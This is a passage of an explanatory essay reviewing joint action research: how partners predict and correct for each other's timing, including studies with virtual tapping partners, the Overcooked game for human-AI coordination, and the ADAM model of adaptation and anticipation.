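# What mutual prediction between people and AI partners requires, according to joint action research

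## What is joint action, and what does it mean for partners to predict each other?

Psychologists use the term joint action for what people do together, such as carrying a table, playing a duet, dancing or helping a child into a coat. *Joint action* (Sebanz, Bekkering and Knoblich, 2006) gives the usual definition, a social interaction in which at least two people "coordinate their actions in space and time" to change something in their environment. Research on it lies between cognitive science and social psychology, with some contributions from philosophy and robotics. Most work on its wordless forms has appeared in the past two or three decades, according to the introductory editorial *Understanding joint action* (2021). A machine can now be one of the partners, such as a robot that holds the other end of the table or a program that plays the other piano part. How much information does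 such a partner need about the person, and how much does the person need to be able to predict about it?

Suppose two people are moving a table that is too heavy for one. The change in the environment is that the table ends up in the next room. They coordinate in time by lifting at the same moment, and in space by keeping the top level and fitting themselves and the table through the door. Each person also needs a grip that complements the other's. Sebanz and colleagues describe someone who drags a table with their hands behind their back to avoid obstacles. A helper who copied that grip would face away from the table, ready to walk in the opposite direction. The helper has to understand why the partner is using that grip and take the other end while facing the table.

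Philosophers have usually required more than this definition, which doesn't mention intentions or agreements. *Minimalist Social-Affective Value for Use in Joint Action* (Lowe, Almér and colleagues, 2016) summarises Michael Bratman's account, in which partners must each intend the outcome, adjust their sub-plans so that they mesh, and be aware of each other's intentions. A less demanding definition can include small children, who build towers and play ball with others at 12 to 18 months, when their grasp of other minds is far from complete. It can also include robots. *Joint Action in Humans* (2018), a chapter written for roboticists, defines joint action as the coordinated actions of "multiple agents" that change the environment, so a robot can take part whether or not it intends anything.

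### The least a partner needs

In *A Minimal Architecture for Joint Action*, Vesper, Butterfill and colleagues (2010) asked what minimum must go on inside an agent for it to take part in joint action. On their account, someone helping to carry a table represents the goal (the table in the next room) and her own task (raise this end, keep it level, walk). She also realises that her task alone will not achieve the goal. They write this as ME + X, where X may be another agent or just some other force, and she need not represent anything more about X.

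Agents use these representations to monitor whether a task or the goal is progressing as it should and to predict how actions will unfold over the next moments. They don't need to monitor everything. For example, someone can lift one side of a two-handled picnic basket while attending only to her own handle and to whether the basket is going up.

The architecture also includes what Vesper and colleagues call coordination smoothers, which are changes in one's own behaviour, or uses of an object, that reliably make coordination simpler. A carrier might exaggerate the turn of her shoulders before a corner, or keep her pace very even. An object with two handles can also help, because the handles make it clear who holds what. Smoothers should matter most when an agent knows least about the other's task, since they make up for the missing information.

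What the architecture leaves out is the important part. It does not require an agent to represent the partner's task, still less the partner's mind. A tango follower needs her own steps and the aim of moving along a path without losing contact, and she may have no representation of the leader's steps at all. The animal evidence here is suggestive and no more. Melis, Hare and Tomasello gave pairs of chimpanzees a shelf of food that they could reach only if both pulled on a rope at about the same time, and the chimpanzees managed it. Each may have understood the other's job. But a chimpanzee could also have succeeded by holding off until the rope went taut. (The animals also chose the better of the available helpers, which a taut-rope rule does not explain.)

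Some later accounts require more than the original minimal architecture. *Predictive joint-action model* (Pesquita, Whitwell and Enns, 2017) restates it as one in which agents monitor and predict each partner's actions. The difference matters for AI because, under the original version, a machine with no representation of the person could still be an adequate partner in some tasks.

Human adults typically go well beyond what the minimal architecture requires. In an experiment by Sebanz, Knoblich and Prinz, which *Understanding joint action* treats as a founding study of the field, participants saw a picture of a pointing finger with a red or green ring on it, and pressed one button for red and another for green. They answered faster when the finger pointed towards the correct button, although its direction was irrelevant. The effect disappeared when a participant responded to only one colour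 and did nothing for the other. It came back when a second person took over the other colour, even though the first person's task had not changed. The common explanation is that each person mentally represented the other's task without needing to. Researchers still disagree about how this works. The minimal architecture also gives no precise predictions for joint actions that involve long-term planning, as its proponents acknowledge.

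### Adaptation, anticipation and forward models

Partners can coordinate by adapting to what the other has already done or by anticipating what the other will do. Someone carrying a table with a partner adapts when she lowers her end to match after her partner's end drops. She anticipates when she sees her partner approaching a doorstep and raises her end beforehand. Van der Steen and Keller (2013) make this distinction for musical timing in *The ADaptation and Anticipation Model (ADAM) of sensorimotor synchronization* and argue that precise but flexible coordination needs both.

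Their clearest evidence for anticipation comes from comparing speeds. Trained ensemble musicians play notes that should coincide within about 30 to 50 milliseconds of each other, while the fastest human reactions to a sound take around 100 milliseconds and average ones about 160. The players must therefore be predicting something rather than waiting to hear each other. They may be predicting only when the next beat will fall, which is enough to keep the gaps between notes small and doesn't require any view of what the other musician wants or thinks.

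In mutual prediction, each partner forecasts the other's next action and acts on that forecast. One partner's action can then make the other's forecast false, which can't happen when only one of them is predicting. For example, two people who meet in a corridor may each reasonably expect the other to keep walking straight, and both step to the same side.

The leading account of how people make such forecasts borrows the idea of a forward model from research on how the brain controls the body. A forward model is an internal simulation that predicts the result of an action. Given the arm's current state and a command to the muscles, it returns the expected next state. An inverse model takes a desired state and returns the command that would produce it. Wolpert, Doya and Kawato (2003), in *A unifying computational framework for motor control and social interaction*, explain why a nervous system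 would need a forward model. Visual feedback takes about 100 milliseconds to process, which is too long to guide the start of a fast movement. So when the brain issues a command, it also sends a copy to the forward model, which predicts the result before sensory feedback arrives. The difference between the predicted and actual results is a prediction error, which is used to correct the model.

They illustrate this with a teapot that may be full or empty. The brain runs two forward models at once. The "empty" model predicts that the pot will leave the table early and rise high, while the "full" model predicts a later, lower lift. The brain then gives more weight to the model that better matches the feedback, and to the controller paired with it.

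Wolpert and colleagues then extend the scheme to other people. An observer takes the partner's posture as the starting state, works out what command she herself would issue from there, and uses her own forward model to predict where the partner's body will be next. They acknowledge that people are much harder to model than arms. The effects of one's actions on another person may take seconds or days to appear, the states that matter are hidden, and nobody can try out arbitrary inputs on a partner, who may simply leave. But they argue that human brains and bodies are similar enough for one's own motor system to be a good first approximation of anyone else's. In 2003 this was mostly a proposal, since they had simulated imitation of one simple movement but not yet the understanding of goals. Some later evidence fits it. When Keller, Knoblich and Repp asked pianists to play duets with recordings,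 the pianists kept better time with recordings of themselves than with those of other pianists. Pesquita and colleagues also argue that joint action may be one of the easier cases, because a shared goal and setting reduce the number of things a partner is likely to do next.

### Five levels of partner model

A partner model is any internal state that lets an agent predict a particular partner. In *Representing relations between individual contributions*, Friebe, Sebanz and Knoblich (2026) note that motor commands, action plans, perceptions and intentions all have to fit together in joint action. An agent might model any of these in its partner, or none of them.

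| Level | What the agent can forecast | What this allows with the table |
|---|---|---|
| No partner model | Nothing about the partner | Lift when the far end rises, and stop when the table stops |
| Timing | When the partner's next movement will come | Lift at the same instant as the partner, and keep in step |
| Next action | What the partner is about to do | Swing one end wide just before the partner turns into the doorway |
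| Goals, abilities and costs | What the partner is after, can manage, and finds hard | Take the heavier end, or avoid the stairs for a partner with a bad knee |
| Beliefs about oneself | What the partner expects the agent to do | Notice that the partner expects a left turn, and give a warning before going right |

The order is a convenience. A program could know a person's goal perfectly well and be hopeless at timing the lift.

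People often coordinate without a model of their partner. In *Psychological Research on Joint Action*, Knoblich, Butterfill and Sebanz (2011) call coordination emergent when it arises without a joint plan. One of their examples is people in neighbouring rocking chairs who start rocking in the same rhythm, even when the chairs have different natural frequencies.

In an experiment by Knoblich and Jordan, pairs of people had to keep a circle on top of a moving target that reversed abruptly at the edges of a screen. One partner could only speed the circle up, and the other could only slow it down. With practice the pairs learned to anticipate the reversals, but they did as well as people working alone only when button presses made a sound, which let each partner learn the timing of the other's presses.

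People can predict a partner's next action by watching the movement as it unfolds or by knowing the partner's task, as when a pedestrian who sees a red light expects the cars to stop. Task knowledge can be enough on its own. In *Joint Action*, a review of the field, Vesper, Abramova and colleagues (2017) describe pairs who had to jump forward different distances and land at the same time. They could not see or hear each other, but each knew how far the other had to jump, which was enough for them to adjust.

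People also take a partner's abilities into account. When pairs moved increasingly long wooden planks, the length at which they switched from lifting alone to lifting together depended on their combined arm span. Bratman's conditions belong to the top level, a partner's beliefs about oneself, which is the level the minimal architecture most clearly does without.

Good coordination does not show which level produced it, as the example of the chimpanzees and their rope illustrates. The same is true of AI. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) uses "partner modeling" for everything from reacting to a partner's observed state to anticipating the partner's next action. Reacting to an observed state is adaptation, which needs no partner model on the definition above. The paper also cautions against treating better coordination between language-model agents as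 evidence that the agents attribute mental states to each other.

### The Overcooked game

Many experiments on AI partners use a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, which Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) introduced in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two players cook in a shared kitchen laid out as a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each soup earns both players the same 20 points, and they try to serve as many as possible before time runs out, which was after 400 steps in the original experiments. At each step, a player moves in one of four directions, does nothing, or interacts with whatever is in front of them. Two players cannot stand on the same square, and if both try to enter the same one at once, neither moves (*On the Utility of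 External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, 2024).

The five original kitchens pose different problems. Cramped Room is so small that the cooks keep bumping into each other, and in Coordination Ring they have to agree on a direction around a loop. Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook a job that is quicker from their side. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across a counter works better than walking them round, though this is not obvious. Forced Coordination is the clearest example of ME + X, because it divides the kitchen so that neither cook can serve a soup alone.

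In a typical failure, one soup is ready and another pot still lacks an onion. The person is near the dishes and is about to pick one up and serve the soup. The best plan for the team is for the person to bring the onion and the AI to serve. An AI that expects its partner to follow this plan also goes for a dish, and nobody brings the onion. A correct prediction avoids this duplication. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), which still tests its agents with people in Overcooked, an agent that expects the person to deliver the soup can start on the onions for the next one. The game is therefore a reasonable test of prediction at the next-action level and, in some kitchens, at the level of abilities. It is a poor test of the fine timing that musicians need, because everything happens in discrete steps on a grid.

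### How an AI partner differs from a human one

Speed is the most visible difference. One planning program in Carroll and colleagues' experiments assumed its partner would move optimally, but people played much more slowly. The delays also differ in kind. A person's delays come from nerves and muscles and are fairly stable. The language-model planners that Szlatincsán and colleagues tested choose a whole action, such as walking to a table, and get information about what the partner did in the meantime only when they next replan.

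The lack of a shared body may be a more fundamental problem. If people predict each other by running their own motor systems, they have no such starting point for predicting a program, and the program has none for predicting them. Wolpert and colleagues make nearly this point when they contrast modelling another person with modelling a pet dog or a humanoid robot. A developer can partly compensate with data. Carroll and colleagues, for example, fitted simple models of human players to about 16 recorded games per kitchen. The person usually has only the few games they play with the AI, so it may well be harder for people to predict the AI than for the AI to predict them.

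Developers often train agents through self-play, in which an agent practises only with copies of itself. Such agents can settle on conventions that work very well between copies but that no one else understands. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, agents that had trained together used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human partner would guess. In Overcooked, agents trained through self-play also did worse with people than agents trained with a model of human play.

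A robot can also be a bad partner even when it carries out its own step correctly. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a correct step can still leave the person unable to continue. For example, a robot might set its end of a table down exactly on the mark while the person is still in the doorway with the other end.

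## How do people keep time together by correcting errors?

Two people who lift a table together have to move at the same moment. Researchers usually study this kind of timing with a much simpler task, in which people tap a finger in time with sounds that may come from a metronome, another person's taps or a computer program. Tappers have no goal to work out and no work to divide, which removes most of what partners might otherwise need to know about each other. If they still keep good time together, they do it with a minimal partner model.

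Konvalinka and colleagues (2010), in *Follow you, follow me*, tested 16 pairs of people on a task like this and analysed the data from 15 of them. The partners had to keep to a given beat, at one of three tempos, while listening to one of the following:

- a steady computer metronome, which both partners heard
- their own taps only, so that neither heard the other
- the taps of just one partner, which both heard (one-way hearing)
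- each other's taps (two-way hearing)

Konvalinka and colleagues used a synchronisation index to measure how well people kept together. The index is close to 1 when one series of taps keeps a constant position relative to the other, and close to 0 when that position wanders. People scored higher with two-way hearing than with one-way hearing. They did as well with a partner who could hear them as with the metronome, which is a little surprising because people tap much less regularly than a machine. They scored lowest with a partner who was irregular and couldn't respond.

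The other main result is that when one partner's interval between taps was longer than usual, the other partner's interval at the same moment tended to be shorter (a negative correlation at lag 0). The other partner's next interval then tended to be longer (a positive correlation at lag 1). Both partners adjusted to each other in this way, so no leader emerged, and Konvalinka and colleagues described the pair as two "hyper-followers". They concluded that partners both predict each other's next tap and adapt to each other. The adaptation is easy to see in the data, but the prediction is harder to find, and looking for it requires first knowing how much people can do by correcting errors alone.

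### Phase correction and period correction

In the most common model, each person has an internal timekeeper, a sort of clock that triggers each tap. Its intervals vary slightly, and so does the delay between its signal and the movement of the finger. Without correction, these variations would add up from tap to tap until the person drifted off the beat. Van der Steen and Keller describe two kinds of correction that prevent this. Both start from the asynchrony, the time between two actions that were meant to coincide.

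Phase correction shifts the next tap by a fixed fraction of the last asynchrony, without changing the timekeeper's tempo. Suppose the beat comes every 500 ms and someone taps 40 ms late. If her fraction is 0.5, she makes up 20 ms by tapping again after 480 ms, while her timekeeper stays set to 500 ms. She is now 20 ms late, so she makes up 10 ms on the next tap, and so on.

Period correction changes the timekeeper itself. With the same fraction and the same late tap, her next interval is again 480 ms, but 480 ms is now her tempo until she corrects it again. This is the right response if the music has sped up, but if she was late only by accident, she is now tapping too fast for a beat that never changed. In the simplest version of the model, someone who used only period correction would swing between late and early indefinitely. Starting from 40 ms late, her taps would be 20 ms late, then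 10, 35 and 42.5 ms early, and then move back the other way. She needs some phase correction to damp the swings.

Phase correction alone can't fully make up for a difference in tempo. If her timekeeper runs 10 ms slow, each interval makes her 10 ms later and each correction removes half of her lateness, so she ends up a constant 20 ms behind. This may not matter much when the difference in tempo is small, but when it is larger she has to change her timekeeper's period.

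According to van der Steen and Keller, phase correction is automatic and works even on errors that people don't notice, although people can partly suppress it. Period correction takes attention and depends on noticing that the tempo has changed. Estimates of both fractions typically fall between 0.2 and 0.8. Neither correction requires predicting tempo changes, but such prediction becomes important in music that speeds up and slows down.

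### What happens when both partners correct

A metronome doesn't respond to the person tapping along with it, but a human partner does. Call the partners Ann and Ben. A(n) is the asynchrony at the nth tap, the time of Ann's tap minus the time of Ben's, so it is positive when Ann is late. Ann corrects a fraction a of each asynchrony and Ben corrects a fraction b. If both have timekeepers set to the same period T, then

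Ann's next interval = T − a·A(n) + Ann's noise

Ben's next interval = T + b·A(n) + Ben's noise

When Ann is late, she shortens her interval to catch up and Ben lengthens his to wait for her. The next asynchrony is the old one plus the difference between these intervals:

A(n+1) = (1 − a − b)·A(n) + noise

So only the sum of the two fractions matters for how quickly an error disappears. Here is what happens to a 40 ms error, leaving out the noise, when Ann's fraction is 0.5:

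| Ben's fraction b | a + b | Asynchrony on successive taps (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 40, 20, 10, 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 40, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 40, −20, 10, −5 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 40, −40, 40, −40 |

With b = 0, Ben doesn't adjust to Ann at all, just as a metronome wouldn't. With b = 0.5, they each correct half the error, and it is gone in one tap. With b = 1, Ben moves the full 40 ms towards Ann while she moves 20 ms towards him, so she is now 20 ms early. This resembles two people in a corridor stepping to the same side, except that neither Ann nor Ben has predicted anything. With b = 1.5, they keep switching which of them is early and never synchronise.

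Each tap multiplies the error by 1 − a − b. The error shrinks only if this number lies between −1 and 1, so a + b must lie between 0 and 2. If a + b is above 2, the partners overshoot by more each time. If it is below 0, which is possible only if one partner moves away from the other, any error keeps growing in the same direction.

Real taps are noisy, so the asynchrony never stays at zero. How much does it vary? Write s for a + b, V for the variance of the asynchrony and N for the variance of the noise. Once the partners have settled into a routine, V is the same from one tap to the next, so V = (1 − s)²V + N. Solving this gives

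V = N / (s(2 − s))

The variance is smallest at s = 1, where it equals the noise. At s = 0.5 or s = 1.5, the standard deviation (the typical spread of the asynchronies) is only about 15% larger than at s = 1, but at s = 0.1 or s = 1.9 it is more than twice as large.

The formula assumes that the noise at each tap is independent of the noise at the last one, which isn't quite true of people. If Ann taps late because her finger was slow, her timekeeper is unaffected, and her next tap will probably be on time anyway. Correcting for the slow finger then creates a new error, so the best sum for people is somewhat below 1.

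The rule explains most of what Konvalinka and colleagues found about how well people kept together. Suppose everyone corrects 0.4 of each asynchrony and adds noise with a standard deviation of 15 ms to each interval. When someone taps with a metronome, the only noise is her own, and her asynchronies have a standard deviation of about 19 ms. When only one person in a pair can hear the other, both add noise but only one corrects, and the standard deviation rises to about 27 ms. When both can hear each other, both correct, and it falls to about 22 ms. The rule therefore predicts that two-way pairs keep together slightly less well than a person and a metronome, whereas the experiment found no difference. Fifteen pairs may be too few to detect a gap that small.

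### Is this mutual prediction?

Two partners who only react to each other would produce the same pattern of correlations, so the pattern doesn't show that the partners were predicting each other. Suppose that Ann and Ben each correct half of the last asynchrony without predicting anything. When Ann is late, her next interval is shorter than usual and Ben's is longer. These intervals happen at the same time, so the correlation at lag 0 is negative. If Ann corrects a fraction a of the asynchrony and Ben corrects a fraction b, the covariance is −ab times the variance of the asynchrony. If Ann happens to produce a long interval, she falls behind, and Ben makes his next interval longer to wait for her, so the correlation at lag 1 is positive.

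With independent noise of equal size, the two correlations are −1/3 and +1/3. If both partners correct some other fraction k, the correlations are −k/(2 − k) and +k/(2 − k), so their signs stay the same for every k between 0 and 1. The partners in the experiment may well have been predicting each other, but this pattern can't show that they were.

Anyone who taps in time, like the ensemble musicians, is at least predicting when the next beat will fall. The timekeeper can make this prediction with a partner model that contains little more than the partner's tempo. Mutual prediction in the fuller sense would mean that Ann forecasts how Ben is about to change his timing and acts on that forecast before he makes the change.

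Van der Steen and Keller describe a way to tell prediction from tracking when the tempo of a sequence keeps changing. Someone who predicts the changes produces intervals that match the sequence's current intervals, which raises the correlation at lag 0. Someone who tracks the changes copies the previous interval, which raises the correlation at lag 1. By this measure, the people in Konvalinka's experiment were tracking. However, researchers developed the measure with sequences that didn't respond to the person. When partners respond to each other, their corrections lower the lag-0 correlation, which could hide some prediction.

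Other models of joint tapping work without an explicit forecast of the partner's next tap. *A Kuramoto model of self-other integration across interpersonal synchronization strategies* (Heggli, Cabral and colleagues, 2019) replaces the timekeepers with coupled oscillators. Each oscillator runs through a repeating cycle and speeds up or slows down depending on how far its current position in the cycle is from the others'. The model links perception and action within each person, and also links the two people to each other.

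Error correction also doesn't always help with the task. In an experiment by Nowicki and colleagues, summarised by van der Steen and Keller, pairs of musicians took turns tapping in time with a metronome. When both musicians' taps made a sound, each tended to pick up the other's timing errors instead of compensating for them, which pulled them off the beat even though the metronome marked it.

### Tapping with a virtual partner

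It is hard to work out how two people affect each other when you don't know how either one responds. Some researchers have therefore replaced one person with a virtual partner, a program whose responsiveness the experimenter sets. In terms of the rule, the experimenter chooses b and measures what happens to a. Repp and Keller published a series of these experiments in 2008, following earlier work by Vorberg, and van der Steen and Keller later built their own model on the same program.

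Six people with musical training, including Repp, tapped along with tones that started 500 ms apart. In the first experiment, the program corrected a fraction of each asynchrony, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The participants' timing was steadiest when the program corrected about 0.44 of each asynchrony. Repp and Keller estimated that the participants themselves corrected about 0.42 on average, and their simulations put the best sum of the two fractions at about 0.87. The participants seemed to correct the same fraction whatever the program did, even when it corrected so much that a lower fraction would have worked better.

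The program in this experiment reacted only to the last tap, yet the lag-0 correlation between its intervals and the person's was close to −0.5. Repp and Keller point out that predicting the program's next interval and matching it would not have helped the participants. If the program lengthens its interval to wait for a late tapper, and she predicts this and lengthens hers too, she will be just as late as before. At least in this simple task, a correct prediction can make timing worse if both partners act on it in the wrong way.

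An AI partner would need to know the person's tempo, but probably not their correction fraction. By the most credible of Repp and Keller's methods, individual fractions ranged from 0.25 to 0.54. A program that always corrected 0.4 would bring the sum of the two partners' fractions to between 0.65 and 0.94. According to the variance formula, even the worst sum in that range gives asynchronies only about 7% more spread out than the best possible sum, so one setting would do for everyone in the group.

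This is fortunate, because the fraction is hard to measure. For one participant, three methods gave estimates of 0.99, 0.78 and 0.54. In later work by Repp and colleagues, people who corrected more with a steady metronome also corrected more with a responsive one, but neither estimate was related to how much the same people corrected after a sudden disturbance in the beat. The fraction may not be a fixed trait that an AI could learn once and then rely on.

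In the second experiment, the program was uncooperative and moved each tone away from the person's taps, with b negative and as low as −1. Someone who kept correcting 0.42 should have lost the beat as soon as b fell below −0.42. But all six participants stayed with the program at every setting, although their timing became less steady and three of them had up to about 2% of their taps missing from the data. To reproduce this in simulations, Repp and Keller had to assume that people greatly increased their phase correction and also used some period correction when the program was most uncooperative. So people change how much they correct when a partner is uncooperative enough, though they may not do it deliberately.

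In the third experiment, the program corrected its period instead, so only the person could hold the tempo steady. Four participants tapped steadily and let the program follow them. The other two, who may not have understood that they were supposed to keep the tempo, let it drift, mostly towards slower tapping, and Repp and Keller left them out of the analysis. They still stayed accurately in time with the program. Partners can be well synchronised and still end up at a tempo that neither of them intended, so how well they keep together does not show which of them sets the tempo.

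The simple model begins to fail in the fourth experiment, where the program's corrections took effect one interval late. People found this difficult when the corrections were large, but they managed. Their timing went through slow swings that Repp and Keller could not reproduce with any mixture of phase and period correction they tried. The program had no timing noise in any of these experiments, which probably made it easier to tap with than a person who made the same corrections.

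Fairhurst, Janata and Keller (2013), in *Being and Feeling in Sync with an Adaptive Virtual Partner*, used the same kind of program while scanning people's brains. People found it easier to keep in time when the program adapted moderately than when it adapted too much. Drawing on this study and on Repp and Keller's, Van der Steen and Keller put the best fraction of each timing error to correct between 0.3 and 0.5, for both the program and the person. Areas along the midline of the brain and areas involved in planning movement were more active with the easier partners. The right lateral prefrontal cortex, which is associated with deliberate control, was more active with the overly adaptive ones.

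Fairhurst and colleagues suggest that the midline activity reflects the social and emotional side of cooperation. That may be right, but the partner was a single equation with one adjustable number. If people felt they were cooperating with someone, the equation produced that feeling without a model of the person.

### Does it matter whether the partner is human?

People might coordinate differently with a program simply because they know it is one. Kirschner and Tomasello found that children drummed more accurately with a person than with a drumming machine or a recording, but that knowledge may not be the reason, since a person in the room differs from a machine in many other ways.

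Mills (2020), in *Cognitive, Neural, and Social Mechanisms of Rhythmic Interpersonal Coordination*, tried to change only whether participants believed their partner was a person or a computer. Participants arrived in pairs, practised drumming together and then went into separate booths. The experimenter told them they would drum with each other for half of the session and with a computer for the other half, but each actually drummed with a virtual partner the whole time. To keep up the pretence, they could see and talk to each other between blocks, and they solved picture puzzles together. The tempo rose and fell, with beats 500 to 600 ms apart. The virtual partner corrected either 10% or 40% of the asynchrony, based on the tap before last.

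Mills recruited 64 people and analysed 44, after excluding 13 who had too little usable drumming data and 7 who had guessed the trick. Believing that the partner was human made no overall difference to accuracy (p = 0.92). The program's responsiveness made a clear difference, with better timing when its correction was set to 0.4. There were some signs that the effect of the belief depended on which partner people said they had found easier. But Mills formed these groups after the experiment, and one had only ten members, so I would treat this as a possibility to test in further work.

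Mills later combined these data with those from a similar experiment, for 74 people in total. The average asynchrony fell from about 54 ms with the less responsive program to about 47 ms with the more responsive one. The belief now had some small effects. When the program was barely responding, people were more accurate if they thought it was a computer, perhaps because they didn't expect it to help.

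Mills also estimated how much people predicted tempo changes. In the first experiment, the estimates were close to zero, on a scale where 0.5 would mean as much predicting as tracking. People mostly seemed to assume that their partner would repeat its last interval. They predicted even less when the program was more responsive, which suggests that people have less to predict when their partner adapts well.

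A program can also help two people who are already playing together. Van Kerrebroeck, Wanderley and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Partners Improve Synchronization in Human-Machine Trios*, tested 48 musically trained adults in 24 pairs, each joined by a third partner that was either a program or a human confederate (someone working with the experimenters). The trios tapped rhythms in which the partners' taps either coincided or alternated. The program used either linear error correction of the kind described above or one of two types of coupled oscillator.

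Trios with a program kept time more accurately and steadily than trios with the confederate. The participants also felt they had synchronised better and had more control over the performance. They reported a stronger social relationship with the virtual partners than with the confederate.

It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from the way the programs responded. A program has no muscles, so its timing can be far more regular than a person's, and by the two-partner rule less noise means smaller asynchronies even if the corrections are the same. In a 2025 talk described by IDMIL, a music technology laboratory, Van Kerrebroeck and two collaborators warned that virtual partner studies often mix up human traits, such as variable timing, with features of the model. One way to separate them would be to give the program as much timing noise as the confederate and see whether the trios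 still did better.

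## When must a partner be predicted rather than followed?

Error correction keeps partners together when they want the same steady tempo and hear each other promptly. It works less well when the tempo keeps changing, when sounds arrive late, or when the partners have different ideas about what comes next. Predicting the partner can help in these cases, but a poor prediction can be worse than none.

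### When the tempo keeps changing

Suppose Ben is speeding up, and the intervals between his taps are 600, 580, 560 and then 540 ms. Ann starts in time with him, with her timekeeper set to 600 ms. If she uses only phase correction and makes up half of each asynchrony, she is 20 ms late after Ben's second interval, 50 ms late after his third and 85 ms late after his fourth. She keeps falling further behind because each of Ben's shorter intervals adds more error than her correction removes.

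Period correction stops the lag from growing but doesn't remove it. To keep up with Ben, Ann has to shorten her timekeeper's period by 20 ms on every beat, and she shortens it only when she is late. If she also corrects her period by half of each asynchrony, she ends up a constant 40 ms late for as long as Ben keeps speeding up.

Van der Steen and Keller designed ADAM, their adaptation and anticipation model, to combine these corrections with a forecast. ADAM is a computer model of someone keeping time with a partner, and it can also play the part of a virtual partner. Its anticipation module takes at least three of the partner's latest intervals, finds the straight line that fits them best and extends the line by one step:

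next interval = a + b(n + 1)

Here n is the number of intervals so far, b is the change from one interval to the next, and a is the line's value at interval zero. For 600, 580 and 560 ms, a is 620 and b is −20, so the forecast for the fourth interval is 540 ms. ADAM adds this to the time of Ben's last tap to predict his next tap. Someone who expected Ben to repeat his last interval would wait 560 ms and be 20 ms late.

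Van der Steen and Keller note that ADAM can also have a tendency to copy the partner's last interval, which makes it behave more like people who track the tempo. A weighted average is a simple way to combine the two. Here is how each method does in three situations:

| Ben's last three intervals (ms) | Ben's next interval (ms) | Copying the last interval | Extrapolating | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
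| 600, 580, 560 | 540, because he is still speeding up | 20 ms late | On time | 10 ms late |
| 600, 580, 560 | 580, because he has begun to slow down | 20 ms early | 40 ms early | 30 ms early |
| 500, 500, 530 | 500, because he had only waited once for Ann | 30 ms late | 40 ms late | 35 ms late |

Extrapolation is the best method only while the trend continues. It overshoots when the trend reverses, and a single long interval can make it predict a slowdown that isn't happening. Using more intervals makes the forecast less sensitive to chance variation. If the intervals vary at random, a forecast from three of them is about 1.5 times as variable as a single interval, while a forecast from five is only slightly more variable than one. But using more intervals also makes the program slower to adjust when the trend changes.

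People seem to both predict and follow changes in tempo. When a tempo alternates between speeding up and slowing down, they overshoot and undershoot at the turns, as they would if extrapolating. Pecenka and Keller, whose work van der Steen and Keller summarise, measured how much people predict tempo changes relative to tracking them. People with more musical experience tended to predict more. The measure was stable over time and helped to explain how well two people synchronised when tapping together.

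The last part of ADAM uses one forward model to predict when its next tone will sound under its current plan and another to predict when the partner will tap, then compares the two times. If the gap is small enough, for example too small for a person to notice, ADAM plays the tone as planned. Otherwise, it uses the interval from either the adaptation module or the anticipation module, whichever the experimenter has chosen as the default.

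If ADAM took Ann's place, this comparison would show before the fourth interval that its current plan will leave it 85 ms late. ADAM is already 50 ms behind and Ben's next interval will be 540 ms, so it needs an interval of 490 ms to land with him. With anticipation as the default, ADAM would play that interval.

All this takes very little knowledge of Ben. The forecast needs only three recent intervals, so a timing-level partner model is enough. More expressive music may require more knowledge of the partner, and van der Steen and Keller suggest giving ADAM a template of the partner's tempo changes when these are complex but systematic.

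Some researchers doubt that anticipation always needs a forecast. On one theory, a violinist finishes a bow stroke on time by keeping the time left in the stroke in a constant ratio to a guide that the brain generates. The player never predicts when the stroke will end. Van der Steen and Keller think both kinds of anticipation may be at work, with forecasts mattering more over short time scales.

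### When sounds arrive late

A delay makes following harder even at a steady tempo, because it adds to the time a musician needs to hear a note and react to it. Transmission delays of roughly 10 to 40 ms are enough to disturb the timing of pianists playing together over a network, according to *Interpersonal predictive coding in piano duets* (Zhang, Yu and Liang, 2026).

Delays can also make partners correct errors they haven't made. Suppose Ann and Ben tap at exactly the same moment, but each hears the other 40 ms late. Each then seems to be 40 ms early. If both use phase correction with a fraction of 0.4, both lengthen every interval by 16 ms, so a 500 ms beat becomes a 516 ms beat. They stay together, but at a slower tempo than either intended. If they also correct their periods, the beat keeps slowing.

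A partner that knew the length of the delay could subtract it, which requires information about the connection rather than the person. People can partly do this when the delay is predictable. In a slow tapping task that Zhang and colleagues describe, asynchronies were sometimes smaller at intermediate delays, and when they were, people anticipated more and depended less on their partner's last interval. Longer delays made timing less stable.

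### When partners have different plans

A changing tempo doesn't always call for prediction. *Tutorial and simulations with ADAM* (Harry and Keller, 2019) simulated virtual agents that kept time with either a sequence of sounds or each other. A single agent needed only phase correction to keep ideal time with a steady sequence, but needed anticipation when the tempo gradually changed.

In the two-agent simulations, each agent planned either a steady or a changing tempo. When both had the same plan, error correction alone gave ideal performance, even if the plan included tempo changes. Anticipation mattered most when one agent planned a steady tempo and the other a changing one.

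The two-partner rule helps explain this. The next asynchrony depends on the difference between the partners' planned intervals, so identical plans cancel out and leave only noise to correct. If Ben plans to make each interval 20 ms shorter than the last while Ann plans to stay at 600 ms, the difference between their plans grows with every beat. Even if each of them corrects 40% of the asynchrony, the asynchrony eventually grows by 25 ms per beat.

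A shared plan can therefore replace a forecast. An AI accompanist that knew where a singer intended to slow down might not need a better prediction method than error correction, although the simulations did not include people.

When only one partner plans a change, that partner can anticipate the resulting error. Varlet, Nozaradan and Keller (2025), in *Dynamic neural processing of self-other synchronization error in interpersonal coordination*, recorded the brain activity of 28 pairs as they improvised movements together. The activity tracked the error between partners more weakly in leaders than in followers, and the tracking peaked earlier in leaders. Varlet and colleagues take this as a sign that leaders rely more on prediction.

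Partners can also agree on the tempo but organise the beats differently. In *Musical interaction is influenced by underlying predictive models and musical expertise*, Heggli, Konvalinka and colleagues (2019) tested this with 11 pairs of highly skilled musicians. Everyone had to tap every 500 ms, counting the taps in one of two ways. In the straight rhythm, four taps filled a two-second bar. In the polyrhythm, three evenly spaced taps filled a 1.5-second bar that had four faster beats underneath.

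The experimenters told the musicians that both partners would always tap the same rhythm. But in some trials, one musician counted the straight rhythm while the other counted the polyrhythm. Each heard only the partner's taps, and every tap made the same sound no matter how hard they hit the pad. If both musicians tapped correctly, their taps would coincide, so each could predict the partner's next tap without knowing how the partner was counting.

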